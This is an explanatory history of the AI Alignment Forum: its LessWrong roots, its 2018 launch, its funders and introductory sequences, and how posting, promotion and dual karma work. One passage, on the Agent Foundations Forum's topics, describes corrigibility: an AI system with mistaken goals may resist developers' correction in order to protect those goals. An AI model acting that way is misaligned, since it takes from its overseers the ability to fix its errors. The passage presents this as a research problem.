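# The AI Alignment Forum from its 2018 launch to its present role

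## Where did alignment researchers talk to each other before 2018?

Alignment research studies how to get a machine to pursue the goals its developers had in mind, when the goal they specified may be only a rough approximation. In the decade before the AI Alignment Forum opened, people doing conceptual work, which proceeds by argument, definition or proof, talked mostly on a group blog, a closed email list and a small website for mathematical research. Those doing empirical work, which reports experiments on trained models, mostly shared their results through preprints and conferences, as other machine learning researchers do. The forum is a website for technical discussion of how to align advanced AI systems. The team that runs LessWrong, an older and much broader discussion site, opened a test version on 10 July 2018 and launched it officially on 29 October, according to the EA Forum's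 entry *AI Alignment Forum*. The lead developer, Oliver Habryka (2018), presented it in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* as a new hub for the field's research and discussion.

### LessWrong from 2009

The group blog was LessWrong. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of safe AI. Yudkowsky had started a mailing list around 2001 and was frustrated by how its members reasoned. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky then turned to AI safety research, made less progress than hoped, and decided to teach the reasoning skills that such research would need. Yudkowsky began teaching them in November 2006 on Overcoming Bias, a blog shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and moved to LessWrong in 2009. The site's beta version went live on 26 February and opened to posts from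 other people on 5 March, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*.

LessWrong was officially about human rationality, but it also covered AI and decision theory (the mathematics of how an agent should choose) from the start. Yudkowsky's near-daily essays, known as the Sequences, drew readers who cared about both. Ruben Bloom of the LessWrong team adds in the *LessWrong FAQ* that AI research is largely research on how minds work, so people interested in better thinking had a reason to follow it.

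Anyone with an account can write a post, and readers can reply in threaded comments and vote posts and comments up or down. A user's karma is the total score of everything they have written. Bloom asks readers to treat an upvote as meaning "I want to see more of this", so a false but interesting post can score well. On the present site, votes from users with more karma count for more. An ordinary vote is worth one point from a user with no karma and two from a user with 1,000, according to LessWrong's *Vote strength* page. Moderators decide which posts go on the front page, and each week they pick about three "curated" posts to email to subscribers, who numbered over 30,000 in January 2025.

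Accounts of LessWrong's decline give different dates, largely because they measure different things. The Google Analytics data in *LessWrong analytics (February 2009 to January 2017)* show traffic generally falling from early 2012. The LessWrong team's *Data Analysis of LW* (2019), which covers posts, comments, votes and views by logged-in users, puts the peak of most measures around 2011, with a plateau or slow decline until 2015 and a steep drop from then to 2017. Bloom (2019), in *A brief history of LessWrong*, mentions only the steep drop and dates it to 2015 and 2016. These accounts are broadly consistent, but the peak of "over 15,000 pageviews a day" given in the site's own history does not fit the analytics data. The analytics total of 52.2 million pageviews over almost eight years averages about 18,000 a day, so the true peak must have been well above that.

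Many core members stopped posting around 2013, before the steep drop. Some talked instead with a growing in-person community in the San Francisco Bay Area, and others, such as the essayist Scott Alexander, preferred to write on their own blogs. By then MIRI had enough supporters that Yudkowsky could stop community-building and return to AI research.

### A separate site for the mathematics

When MIRI's researchers sent academics to LessWrong to read about decision theory, the academics wondered why people on the same site were discussing polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter. (Yudkowsky had written a long and popular Harry Potter fan fiction about rationality.) In the announcement thread *New forum for MIRI research* (2015), one of the organisers gave this as a reason for a separate site. The new site, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, opened to outside contributors in March 2015 with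 MIRI as its sponsor. Many of its first users came from a closed email group on decision theory or had written on the subject on LessWrong.

Its scope was deliberately narrow. *Welcome new contributors* (2015) listed six topics from MIRI's research agenda, all theoretical. One was logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no finite reasoner can, so a realistic theory needs a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that the reasoner has not yet proved or refuted. Another was corrigibility, meaning a system's openness to correction. A system that can reason about its own future has a reason to protect its current goals, because it is less likely to achieve them if someone changes them. If the developers made a mistake in those goals, the system may resist correction.

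General advances in AI and machine learning were off-topic unless a post applied them directly to one of these problems. Human rationality, effective altruism, the philosophy of mind and "non-technical philosophizing" were also off-topic.

Outsiders could not post directly there at first. The administrators borrowed a system of graded privileges from MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians, whose founders advised them. A newcomer signed in with a Facebook account, which kept out some spam, and posted a link to something written elsewhere. At first only members could see the link. One "Like" from a member allowed other members to reply, and a second made the link visible to everybody. Newcomers who linked to their own good original work could then get permission to post directly.

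Commenters disputed the list of excluded subjects on the first day. An early wording had ruled out anything that could not yet "be usefully formalized or modeled mathematically". A reader objected that this would encourage empty formalism, and an organiser softened it. The organisers kept the exclusion of general machine learning. One commenter warned that this exclusion could put off AI researchers who were sympathetic to safety and wanted to talk mostly about it. Another declined to take part and told the organisers to "enjoy your anti-rationalist ivory tower".

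The blunt commenter also argued that recommendation systems at Google and Facebook could already show whisky advertisements to alcoholics, and that learning to constrain such systems by their creators' values would do some good immediately. The work would also teach theorists something, because theory and practice have usually advanced together in engineering. The commenter thought work on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that no real computer could run, diverted talent. A contributor who worked for MIRI replied that the limit on topics was less strict than it sounded. A post arguing that deep learning can or cannot learn human values would be welcome, as would a small demonstration of value learning, but a report on how deep learning performs at standard tasks would not. The contributor still maintained that a safety problem is easier to solve first for a machine with unlimited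 computing power, and that researchers could ask afterwards which practical algorithms might replace the ideal parts.

The two sides disagreed about how much the details of real systems matter, and in 2015 neither had evidence that could settle the question. Later developments have favoured the critics on one point, because alignment researchers now worry about trained neural networks, and a site that treated news of progress in them as off-topic was badly placed to attract the people who understood them.

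### Preprints, conferences and peer review

Those people already had a publication system. Its quickest part is arXiv, a free online archive of more than three million papers in physics, mathematics, computer science and other subjects. Moderators sort submissions by subject and check that they have scholarly value, but Rutgers University Libraries caution that arXiv does not peer-review them. Authors may post a paper there before or when they submit it to a journal. Such a paper is called a preprint, and anyone can read and cite it.

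In peer review, other researchers in the field read, criticise and score a paper before an editor or conference committee decides whether to accept it. In machine learning, the prestigious venues are mostly conferences, and NeurIPS is among the largest. Its reviewers had four weeks for the 2026 round, from 29 May to 25 June (NeurIPS, 2026). A week of emergency reviewing followed in July, and the area chairs, who each oversee a batch of papers, had until 22 July to write their first summaries. Authors saw the reviews only after that.

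The NeurIPS 2025 main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions, or 24.5%, according to official figures relayed by the forum user root (2025) in *NeurIPS 2025 Decision Storm*. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) maintains that limited venue space played a negligible part in those decisions compared with scientific merit. Acceptance is therefore supposed to give some indication of quality, but the procedure has weaknesses. For example, reviewers bid for the papers they want to review, and the NeurIPS *Main Track Handbook* (2026) acknowledges that a small number have bid deceptively in the past.

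This system suits finished results, but it is less useful to someone with an incomplete argument who wants criticism of it within a week.

### The case for one conversation

By late 2016 LessWrong no longer met that need either. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, argued for restoring it in *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus* (Salamon, 2016). She believed that the world faced a puzzle it might not survive, that AI safety was part of it, and that people could solve it only by thinking together in a way that accumulates. For that, she argued, they needed a single conversation, in which participants reply to one another, share vocabulary and build on arguments that others have already tested. When somebody points out an error, the author must either take it into account or answer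 it.

This kind of conversation depends on people having read the same things, and LessWrong had once supplied posts that everyone in the community could assume everyone else had read. Salamon thought that in 2016 people were still writing good material, but across many sites, and that no place remained where enough upvotes would guarantee that the right people read a post and responded. A writer could ignore contrary evidence without anyone noticing, and the result was "a series of non sequiturs".

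Salamon was writing about a whole community and offered no data, so the argument depends on whether readers recognised the description, and many did. It is also in tension with the reasoning behind the Agent Foundations Forum, whose organisers had deliberately left the shared site because its other users embarrassed them in front of academics. A shared site gives a writer more readers and critics, but a narrow one makes it easier to bring in a specialist who has no interest in the other topics.

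The most detailed reply came from a user called Alexandros, who agreed with the goal but doubted the proposed way of reaching it. Alexandros wrote that nobody could tell who owned or ran LessWrong, that its code, adapted from Reddit's, was tangled, and that its name had acquired painful associations. Alexandros's more fundamental objection was that the site expected people to publish on it if they wanted a discussion there, which put off strong writers who liked their independence, including Hanson and Alexander. Alexandros preferred a site that mainly collected links to work published elsewhere, but thought that any version needed one person with clear authority. Salamon proposed Matthew Graves, a moderator who posted as Vaniver, and many commenters agreed.

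### LessWrong 2.0

Graves found that organising a rebuild took more time than he had, and skills he lacked. Habryka joined in 2017 and did most of the work (Graves, 2017, *LW 2.0 open beta starts 9/20*). He and Ben Pace worked on the site full time, with part-time help from Graves at MIRI and from several others. An $80,000 grant from the Centre for Effective Altruism paid for most of the project.

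*Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0* (2017) described what had gone wrong with the old site. The code dated from about 2009, and almost every developer who tried to contribute to it gave up. The site had only ever had a few dedicated moderators at a time, working with crude tools, and they tended to burn out. Habryka attributed both problems to a lack of authority, money and motivation, since for years nobody had had all three.

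The new site ran on modern code, with better tools against spam and vote manipulation. Much of the rest of the plan responded directly to Salamon and Alexandros. Habryka wanted good posts to enter a lasting canon that later writers could build on or overturn. He compared the existing community to a physics with no journals and a single textbook about ten years old. The team built a way to automatically copy new entries to LessWrong for writers who preferred their own blogs, and planned to let trusted authors moderate comments on their own posts.

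A new post would at first appear only on its author's page and to that author's subscribers, so that weak posts didn't crowd out strong ones. Moderators or users with high karma could then promote it to the front page. A vote's weight would initially be the base-5 logarithm of the voter's karma, so a user with 125 karma would cast votes worth 3 points and one with 3,125 karma would cast votes worth 5. The logarithm would give experienced users more say while keeping the most prolific from dominating the voting.

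The new site's open beta began on 20 September 2017. Graves had promised a vote among users with more than 1,000 karma, and if they rejected the new site, LessWrong would probably become a read-only archive. Under a third of the 376 eligible users voted, with 102 choosing the new site and 15 the archive, according to the *LW migration announcement* (2018). The new software took over the lesswrong.com address on 22 March 2018.

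After the relaunch, posting recovered more than commenting did. In the team's 2019 analysis, posts, votes and views had all risen from their low point, and about three-quarters as many people posted each month as in earlier years. The typical post was twice as long, at around 1,000 words. Comments remained far below their former level. In a November 2018 thread, *History of LessWrong some data graphics*, one long-standing user remembered days with hundreds of comments and found it strange that posts on AI alignment now drew so few compared with earlier decision theory posts. The user assumed that fewer people had worked on the subject then, but gave no count for alignment posts. A member of the site's team replied with the team's own graphs and agreed that the relaunch had done relatively little to increase the number of comments.

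## Why was a new forum built, and why on top of LessWrong?

The LessWrong team built the forum because alignment researchers at different organisations had no good place to discuss one another's work. The team put it on LessWrong because many of those researchers already read that site and a few developers could run both on the same software. By July 2018 the team had been talking to the people behind the Agent Foundations Forum for several months, so the idea dates from about when LessWrong moved to its new code.

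### From beta to launch

Raymond Arnold, one of LessWrong's developers, announced the beta on 10 July 2018. The team first ran it as a closed test to find bugs and learn whether researchers liked the approach. It copied over some suitable LessWrong posts and invited a few people to write new ones.

Readers then saw far more new posts than they expected, because the beta coincided with MIRI's summer programme for early-career researchers. The programme ran from 27 June to 14 July, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI, 2018) at the University of California, Berkeley. Everyone there spent 10 July writing up ideas for the forum, and *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* (Pace, 2019) collects the 28 resulting posts. Most of the titles concern decision theory, probability or idealised agents. One of the few about machine learning was "Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning", by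 Daniel Filan of CHAI.

Some readers complained that so many posts at once were hard to digest, and that each would get less discussion than it deserved. The organisers had not expected so many, since a similar effort the year before had produced about two. They had wanted the posts to appear together so that participants would comment on one another's work, but this happened less than they had hoped. The 28 posts have since received 203 comments by the counts on Pace's page, but 59 are on two posts by the MIRI researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, and the median post has five. MIRI's programme held another writing day on 22 August 2019, and Pace (2019) gathered its posts in *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019*.

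The forum officially launched on 29 October 2018. Habryka said it had been in open beta for two months, so the closed test probably lasted until late August. The developers were Habryka, Ben Pace, Arnold and Jim Babcock. They consulted researchers at MIRI, CHAI and the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind, and planned to recruit a moderator from each. They also worked with MIRI to import the contents of the Agent Foundations Forum and redirect its web addresses, and they intended to close that forum within weeks.

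The team thanked five backers. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports other organisations working to reduce existential risks, had given $100,000 for LessWrong 2.0 in February or March 2018, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. The money went through the Center for Applied Rationality. EA Grants, a Centre for Effective Altruism programme, had paid for most of the LessWrong rebuild. The other three backers were individuals: Nick Beckstead, who investigated grants for the funder Open Philanthropy; Matt Wage, who by 2019 was helping to choose grants for the Long-Term Future Fund; and Eric Rogstad, who had given $10,000 to LessWrong 2.0 and helped with its architecture. Both institutional grants were for LessWrong as a whole, so the cost of the forum itself can't be worked out from them.

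### What researchers lacked

The team's first priority was to avert catastrophes from misaligned AI, and it thought it could contribute most by building an online hub for the field, according to the statement of purpose quoted on the EA Forum. The team added that twenty years earlier it might have funded a conference or a journal, but it now expected work to be reviewed faster on a website.

The team built a new site partly because the design of the Agent Foundations Forum made that forum hard to maintain and made it difficult to bring in new researchers. The old forum also focused on agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents that MIRI favoured, which was one of several approaches to alignment. The team thought that AI had changed enough to make conversation between these approaches more important.

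The team surveyed the people it had invited to the beta, and 34 replied. Respondents imagined a forum with one post a day and rated how often they wanted to see each type of content. A score of 1 meant once a year, 2 every three or four months, 3 every month or two, 4 every week or two, and 5 a third of all posts.

| Type of content | Mean score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| New theoretical research of the kind done at MIRI or CHAI | 4.4 |
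| New machine learning research of the kind done by the safety teams at OpenAI or DeepMind | 4.2 |
| Informal discussion of research methods, assumptions and competing agendas | 4.1 |
| Clearer explanations or summaries of earlier alignment research | 3.7 |
| Formal discussion of interesting topics with an uncertain link to alignment | 3.5 |
| Informal discussion of basic questions about advanced AI | 3.3 |
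| Interesting technical ideas with no link to alignment | 2.2 |
| Ordinary forecasting of when and how advanced AI will arrive | 2.2 |

The steps on the scale are uneven, so the scores are better for ranking preferences than for estimating the preferred mix of posts. But they support the decision to widen the scope. Machine learning research came within 0.2 points of theory, a small gap among 34 people. Discussion of why people pursue one agenda rather than another, which researchers rarely publish in papers, scored third highest.

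Several blogs already published research of these types. OpenAI had one, DeepMind's safety team had just started another, and Paul Christiano of OpenAI wrote at ai-alignment.com. The LessWrong team objected that none of these sites was set up for discussion among the 50 to 100 people it counted as working in the field. A company blog publishes its own researchers' findings, but a researcher at another company who disagrees has to reply somewhere else. People could reply on LessWrong, but writers there couldn't tell how much their readers already knew, so they had to either explain the basics again or lose part of the audience.

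Anna Salamon had described much the same problem for LessWrong's whole community in 2016, but the team's remedy was more restrictive than Salamon's. The beta announcement described a "semi-private forum" that anyone could read but only invited members could write on directly. Habryka recalled in 2021 that almost every researcher the team consulted had refused to take part in an open forum because the discussion on most of them is so poor. Habryka argued that the restriction was almost the whole benefit of the new site for those researchers.

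The team wanted to make it easier for newcomers to get in, but a restricted site makes it harder. Many people on LessWrong had contributed to the subject without any professional or social link to the research organisations. The team therefore copied everything on the forum to LessWrong, where anyone could comment, and let members bring the best outside contributions to the forum. Habryka told would-be researchers that commenting on forum posts on LessWrong was the best way to begin.

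### The case for joining it to LessWrong

LessWrong's software already existed, which was one advantage of building on it. When the Centre for Effective Altruism announced its grants in *Effective Altruism Grants project update*, a commenter could not see how anyone would spend £60,000 on improving LessWrong. Someone replied with an estimate that the Reddit code behind the old LessWrong had taken at least ten person-years to write. The new site had so far taken about one, and the writer of the reply thought that less than half of its planned features were finished. A separate alignment forum would have needed many of the same features, and somebody to maintain them. In 2021 Habryka still said the team's limited capacity was the biggest obstacle to separating the two sites, but was open to reconsidering if the forum ever had a dedicated team.

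The shared software was not ideal for mathematicians. A researcher who had used the Agent Foundations Forum listed several faults in how the beta handled LaTeX, the notation mathematicians use to typeset formulas. For example, copied formulas stayed linked to the originals, so editing one silently changed another. On the old forum, the researcher could write an essay in an ordinary LaTeX editor and paste it in with little extra work, but the new editor did not allow this. Habryka was reluctant to give every LessWrong writer a special field for LaTeX definitions, since most posts there contain no formulas, but offered to consider one for the Alignment Forum alone. By the launch, the team had added LaTeX to the plain-text editor, which solved part of the problem.

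Habryka's main argument in 2021 was that a discussion site needs a critical mass of active people, enough that a post will probably get a good reply. Writers who get no good replies stop posting, which leaves even less to read. Online forums have trouble competing for attention, and few people regularly check several of them. Many of the researchers the team most wanted were already checking LessWrong, so a forum joined to it would start with an audience. Habryka wrote that earlier attempts at alignment forums had usually failed to reach critical mass, and he expected that the new one would have failed too if it had stood alone.

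Habryka did not name the failed forums or give figures for them. The obvious example is the Agent Foundations Forum, but it was also narrow and difficult to join, so we cannot tell from its history how much being separate mattered. LessWrong was less certain to provide discussion than the argument implies, because commenting there had not recovered after the relaunch. Still, it had a working site, full-time staff and regular readers who cared about alignment, and in 2018 no other site could offer researchers all of these.

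The beta invitees also rated whether the connection to LessWrong would lead them to contribute less or more, from 0 to 6, with 3 meaning that it did not matter. The mean was 3.7 and the median 3, and only one person answered below 3. At least 17 of the 34 therefore chose exactly 3, and most of the others expected the connection to make them contribute more.

This is good evidence that the connection did not put off the researchers who answered. It is weaker evidence that the connection attracted them, because people are bad at predicting their own behaviour. It doesn't show whether the connection was a good idea overall, because the LessWrong team chose whom to invite, and anyone who disliked LessWrong enough to ignore the invitation was probably missing from the results.

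The team conceded that the main drawback of building on LessWrong was the site's reputation, which had already helped to drive the Agent Foundations Forum's organisers away. In 2021 an interpretability researcher raised a newer version of the concern. The site prominently featured Scott Alexander's essays, and *The New York Times* had made Alexander a figure in American cultural disputes. The researcher worried that if the public linked AI safety with one side of those disputes, the subject could become as politicised as climate change. Habryka called this a valid concern and said that the team had discussed it with people more than almost anything else when starting the forum, but maintained that the connection was worth the risk.

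A separate web address helped protect the forum's reputation among people who only read it. A professor who followed a link to alignmentforum.org would see only alignment posts and the forum's own scores, not LessWrong's posts on other topics such as cryonics. But a professor who was not a member had to reply on LessWrong, so the separate address did much less for specialists from outside the community who might have wanted to join in.

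Some LessWrong users disliked the arrangement for other reasons. One resented the special marks on forum members' posts and votes because they made everyone else seem less important. The same user could also imagine LessWrong as a collection of specialised subjects, each displayed separately, and wanted a way to hide the alignment posts.

### Three sequences for newcomers

To give newcomers a starting point, the team arranged for researchers from MIRI, OpenAI and CHAI to publish three sequences, series of posts meant to be read in order. Each sequence introduced a different approach. New posts would appear about once a day for six to eight weeks.

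Demski and Garrabrant wrote the first, *Embedded Agency* (2019), to explain MIRI's research. It begins with a problem in the standard theory of rational action, which treats an agent as separate from the world it acts on. It illustrates that theory with Alexei, a video game player. Alexei affects the game only through the controller, sees it only through the screen, and can hold every possible game in his head. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. AIXI, the ideal agent that critics of the Agent Foundations Forum had complained about, is a mathematical version of Alexei.

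Emmy, by contrast, is part of the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store a full model of it, and she is made of the same material, so she can alter herself or break down. Demski and Garrabrant divide the resulting difficulties into four connected problems:

- **Decision theory.** Emmy's choice is itself a fact about the world, so it is unclear what it means for her to compare it with choices she will not make.
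- **Embedded world-models.** Emmy has to learn about a world that is too large for any of her hypotheses to describe correctly.
- **Robust delegation.** Emmy may build a more intelligent successor, or become one, and needs it to keep pursuing her goals.
- **Subsystem alignment.** Emmy may create parts of herself, deliberately or by accident, that pursue goals of their own.

Writing a program that solves the decision theory problem is harder than it sounds. Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. The agent is a program that knows its own code and searches for proofs about what each choice would yield. If it finds a proof that taking $5 yields more than taking $10, it takes $5. Otherwise it takes $10.

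Let P be the statement "if the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets $0". If P has a proof, an agent that searches for long enough will find it and take the $5. The first half of P is then true, and so is the second, because the agent did not take the $10 and logic counts an "if" statement with a false condition as true. So a proof of P would make P true, and the agent can prove this about itself. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that if one can prove that a proof of some statement would make it true, one can prove the statement itself. P therefore has a proof, and the agent takes the $5. More time to think does not help, because it lets the agent find the proof.

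In the comments on the opening post, *Embedded Agents*, Garrabrant explained that the problems were mostly ones MIRI had worked on before. MIRI had previously listed them as things to understand before aligning an AI, while the sequence presented them as parts of one mystery. Garrabrant compared this research to science and most other alignment research to engineering. In this comparison, other researchers propose a plan, look for flaws and try to fix them, while MIRI's group was accumulating understanding until the problem looked easier. Garrabrant thought this made the work more useful if advanced AI was a long way off, and less likely to become obsolete after a major change in the field. Several readers wrote that they had understood MIRI's research for the first time.

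Demski and Garrabrant published *Embedded Agency* on arXiv as well as on the forum. According to MIRI's page for the work (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), they released hand-drawn and text versions in 2018 and put a lightly rewritten version on arXiv in early 2019.

Christiano's sequence was about iterated amplification, a method for training AI systems that are more capable than the people supervising them. Such training is difficult because a person cannot reliably judge work they do not understand. The method starts with a person whose goals are right by definition. That person trains a first assistant, then works with many copies of it, splitting a hard question into easier parts for the copies to answer. The team can judge more difficult work than the person could alone, so it supervises the training of a slightly better assistant. Copies of the new assistant then form a stronger team,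 and the process repeats. If each team passes on the right goals to its successor, the final system should have them too.

Christiano's *Iterated Amplification* sequence has five parts, which move from the problem and the intuitions behind the method to the method itself and its unsolved components. In the preface, Christiano promised enough background to follow most public discussion of the idea. He considered it the most concrete framework available for aligning powerful machine learning systems, but called it a research programme rather than a finished solution.

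Iterated Amplification can succeed only if people can split up any question that matters without losing something essential, and if none of the parts does harmful work of its own. A reader later asked whether it was still being pursued as an alignment paradigm. Christiano replied that it was still a plausible way to train very capable systems, but that there were limits on what such systems could learn to do. These limits had led to work on a related method, which also failed in some cases.

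Rohin Shah of CHAI compiled *Value Learning*, largely from posts that other researchers had already published elsewhere. It is about whether an AI system could work out what people want by watching what they do. The first part covers the ambitious version of the idea, in which the system infers a complete utility function (a score for every possible outcome) and then acts to maximize that score.

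People make mistakes, so a system that assumes everything a person does is right can learn to copy the person but not to do better. To do better, it has to separate what the person wants from the errors they make in pursuing it. Shah (2018), in *Alignment Newsletter #31*, summarised an argument by the researcher Stuart Armstrong that behaviour alone cannot reveal this. If R is what a person wants, p is the way they plan, and π is everything they would do in every situation, then π = p(R). An observer sees only π, which many combinations of p and R could produce. Reversing both parts of any combination that fits gives another that also fits. For example, a person who wants money and plans well behaves exactly like a person who wants to lose money and always picks the worst plan for losing it. An AI system that inferred the second combination and then pursued the goal efficiently would ruin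 the person, and preferring the simplest explanation of the behaviour does little to rule out such mistakes.

Shah concluded that the obvious version of ambitious value learning faced major and perhaps insurmountable obstacles, but thought extra assumptions or a different formulation might avoid them. The second part of the sequence therefore reconsiders whether an advanced AI needs a utility function. Shah asked readers to try to disprove the arguments and to post summaries and questions in the comments.

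Shah's newsletter was also an early example of the conversation between approaches that the team wanted. In it, Shah recommended the first *Embedded Agency* post and questioned a later one, on decision theory. Shah suggested that people seem to imagine alternatives by building rough models of cause and effect, so there may be no single correct way to do it. Another of MIRI's problems, how to learn when none of one's hypotheses is true, reminded Shah of a familiar cause of bad results in machine learning. That issue of the newsletter has no comments on LessWrong.

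The forum still recommends all three sequences under *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, along with a later one, Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles*. One reader has asked for an update that includes courses such as AGI Safety Fundamentals. All four sequences are conceptual, although the beta invitees had wanted machine learning research almost as much as theory.

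## How does a post or comment get onto the forum?

Members publish directly on the forum. Everyone else posts on LessWrong, and their work appears on the forum only if a member or an administrator decides to show it there. Since August 2021, non-members have also been able to submit work for consideration on the forum itself, but everything they submit goes onto LessWrong too.

### One database behind both sites

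The AI Alignment Forum and LessWrong share their code and a database of posts, comments and user accounts, according to the forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021). A LessWrong user can therefore log in at alignmentforum.org with an existing account. A developer commented under the forum's launch FAQ that such a user would see "not a member" in the top right corner.

A forum post is, in effect, a LessWrong post that the software also displays at a second address. One LessWrong user made this point during the beta, hoping that everyone would someday be able to invent their own karma scores and views of LessWrong, in which case the forum would just be LessWrong restricted to a particular set of people. This is nearly right, but the forum also shows selected work by people outside the set.

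Crossposting from the forum to LessWrong is automatic. According to the *LessWrong FAQ*, crossposted posts have an omega (Ω) next to the title and a warning that they may be especially technical.

LessWrong posts and comments appear on the forum only if a person chooses to put them there. In the comments on Peter Hase's *The alignment forum should have more transparent membership* (2021), Habryka described the forum's content as a "strict subset" of LessWrong's. Every post and comment on the forum is also on LessWrong, but most of LessWrong's content, including much of its writing about AI, is not on the forum.

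Researchers cannot publish on the forum without also publishing on LessWrong. Habryka pointed out that the forum can have stricter standards than LessWrong but cannot have separate ones, because LessWrong has to carry everything the forum accepts.

Forum readers also don't see all the LessWrong comments on a post. In the thread *Is there a way to filter on Lesswrong for all posts*, one reader who liked to browse the forum disliked missing most of them. Another user suggested opening a post on the forum and changing the web address to LessWrong's, which works because both sites display the same post. GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to LessWrong, also has a view that lists only forum posts and seems to include their LessWrong comments.

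### Promotion

When a member or administrator promotes a LessWrong post or comment, it appears on the forum and stays on LessWrong. The published rules don't require anyone to ask the author first.

The 2021 FAQ offers a rule of thumb rather than a checklist for what to promote. A thought belongs on the forum if a researcher would raise it at a workshop or with a colleague in the lab. The team wanted researchers to be able to trust that everything they read there would interest them, and accepted that the forum would therefore leave out some suitable work.

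Officially, any member can promote any post or comment, but posts have at times been harder to promote than comments. At one point, only eight people could bring a non-member's post to the forum. They included Garrabrant, Demski and Shah, who had written or compiled two of the introductory sequences. Other members could suggest a post, and Graves usually handled the suggestions and had the final say. Any member could bring over a comment, and the software did so automatically when a member replied to a LessWrong comment with a forum comment. Otherwise, forum readers would have seen the reply but not the comment it answered.

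Few members used these powers much. One told Habryka in 2021 that they had occasionally promoted comments but never anyone else's post, and sometimes pressed the "suggest" button when they were unsure. Habryka replied that a few users did almost all the promoting. No one systematically checked every LessWrong post, so when a post was missing from the forum, often nobody had considered it.

In 2021 Habryka advised authors who thought a piece had been overlooked to wait a day and then write to the team through the site's chat button, which would get them a straightforward answer within 24 hours. Habryka was receiving one or two such requests a month and could have handled ten times as many.

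### Two karma totals

Arnold explained in the LessWrong announcement of the beta that the forum has its own karma so that its scores reflect what technical researchers think. A post on alignmentforum.org shows only its forum score. On LessWrong, the forum score appears beside the ordinary score, in smaller type and marked with an omega. Users also have two karma totals on LessWrong, a main one that combines both sites and a second for the forum alone.

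Members can vote with forum karma, and so can anyone who has had at least one post or comment promoted. Their votes on a forum post change both its forum score and its LessWrong score, even when cast on LessWrong. Anyone else's vote changes only the LessWrong score.

For simplicity, suppose every vote is worth one point. A forum post gets upvotes from 30 LessWrong users who have no forum vote and 5 who do. Its score is 35 on LessWrong and 5 on the forum. If the 30 then switch to downvotes, its LessWrong score falls to −25 and its forum score stays at 5.

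Real scores are harder to interpret because votes differ in weight. *TsviBT's Shortform* (TsviBT, 2024) is a single post that collects short notes and appears on both sites. In November 2026 LessWrong showed 7 points and a forum score of 4 for the post itself, and 92 points and a forum score of 37 for the highest-rated note. Some of the note's 55-point gap must come from readers without a forum vote. The rest may come from people whose vote is worth more on LessWrong than on the forum, so one cannot tell from the gap how many outsiders voted.

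Many more people can vote on the forum than are members, because a non-member gains a vote when a member promotes their comment. By August 2021 several hundred people had contributed but only 50 to 100 were members, so most contributors were non-members who had gained a vote through promotion. Their votes are weighted by the karma they have earned on the forum, so a newcomer's vote probably counts for less than an established researcher's.

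### What an author may do after promotion

Non-members whose work is promoted to the forum keep full ownership of it. They can reply directly on the forum to comments on that piece, but they cannot start a new post there without review or comment freely on other people's posts.

In 2021 this right to reply applied only to a post's primary author. Coauthors who were not members could not answer comments or edit the post. Habryka called the inability to reply a bug and promised to fix it that night. He was less sure what to do about editing, because the proper solution was a system with different levels of access, like Google Docs, which would take a lot of work to build.

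Most other features of the forum also come from LessWrong, and its FAQ refers readers to the *LessWrong FAQ* for the moderation rules. Under those rules, authors with more than 50 karma can moderate comments on posts that appear only on their personal blogs, and those with more than 2,000 can also moderate comments on their front-page posts. They can delete comments and ban particular users from commenting on their posts.

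### An example

Suppose that Maya, a graduate student who is not a member, has an idea about how to inspect a neural network.

1. Maya posts the idea on LessWrong. Anyone can read it there, and LessWrong users can vote and comment. Visitors to alignmentforum.org do not see it, and it has no forum score.
2. Tom, a forum member, promotes the post. It now appears on alignmentforum.org, where readers see only its forum score. On LessWrong it gains an omega and a second score. Comments that LessWrong users have already written remain on LessWrong alone, unless someone promotes them too. Maya can now vote on forum content.
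3. Priya, another member, comments on the forum. Readers of both sites see the comment. On LessWrong it sits among everyone else's comments, with a mark that shows it came from the forum.
4. Lena, a LessWrong user who has never had anything promoted, replies to Priya on LessWrong. LessWrong readers see the reply. Forum readers see Priya's comment with nothing beneath it.
5. Maya answers Priya on the forum, which she may do because the post is hers. Readers of both sites see her answer. She also answers Lena on LessWrong, but forum readers cannot see that exchange.
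6. Tom thinks Lena has found a real mistake and promotes her reply. Forum readers can now see it, and Lena gains a forum vote. Maya can respond to her on the forum, where the rest of the discussion is.

Maya is still not a member after this, so if she writes another post the next month, it will also need approval before it appears on the forum.

The fourth step was already a worry during the beta, when a LessWrong user asked whether forum authors would be notified of replies on LessWrong or would mostly ignore them. The team had not decided, but the authors it had heard from wanted LessWrong comments to be easier to find. The team expected the best arrangement to depend on the number and quality of the comments.

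### How the rules changed

| | July 2018 (beta) | October 2018 (launch) | August 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can publish without review | People invited by a few administrators | 50 to 100 members | 50 to 100 members |
| Who can bring work over from LessWrong | Administrators | Members and moderators | Members and administrators |
| What a non-member can do | Comment on LessWrong and hope an administrator tags the comment | Post or comment on LessWrong and hope for promotion | The same, or submit to the forum for review |
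| What promotion gives the author | A forum vote | A forum vote and the right to reply | A forum vote and the right to reply |

Arnold had warned that the beta rules might change and said the team was still discussing how to select content after the launch. The biggest change at launch was that members could promote other people's work. Administrators no longer had to find everything themselves, but the team had to trust the judgement of each person it admitted.

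The August 2021 rules, which followed complaints earlier that year, gave non-members a way to get a definite answer on their submissions. They can now submit a post or comment on alignmentforum.org. According to a notice on the site, it enters a review queue and the team will accept or reject it within three days. If the team rejects it, the author gets an explanation of at least one sentence. A few months before the rules, Hase had suggested giving a one-sentence reason.

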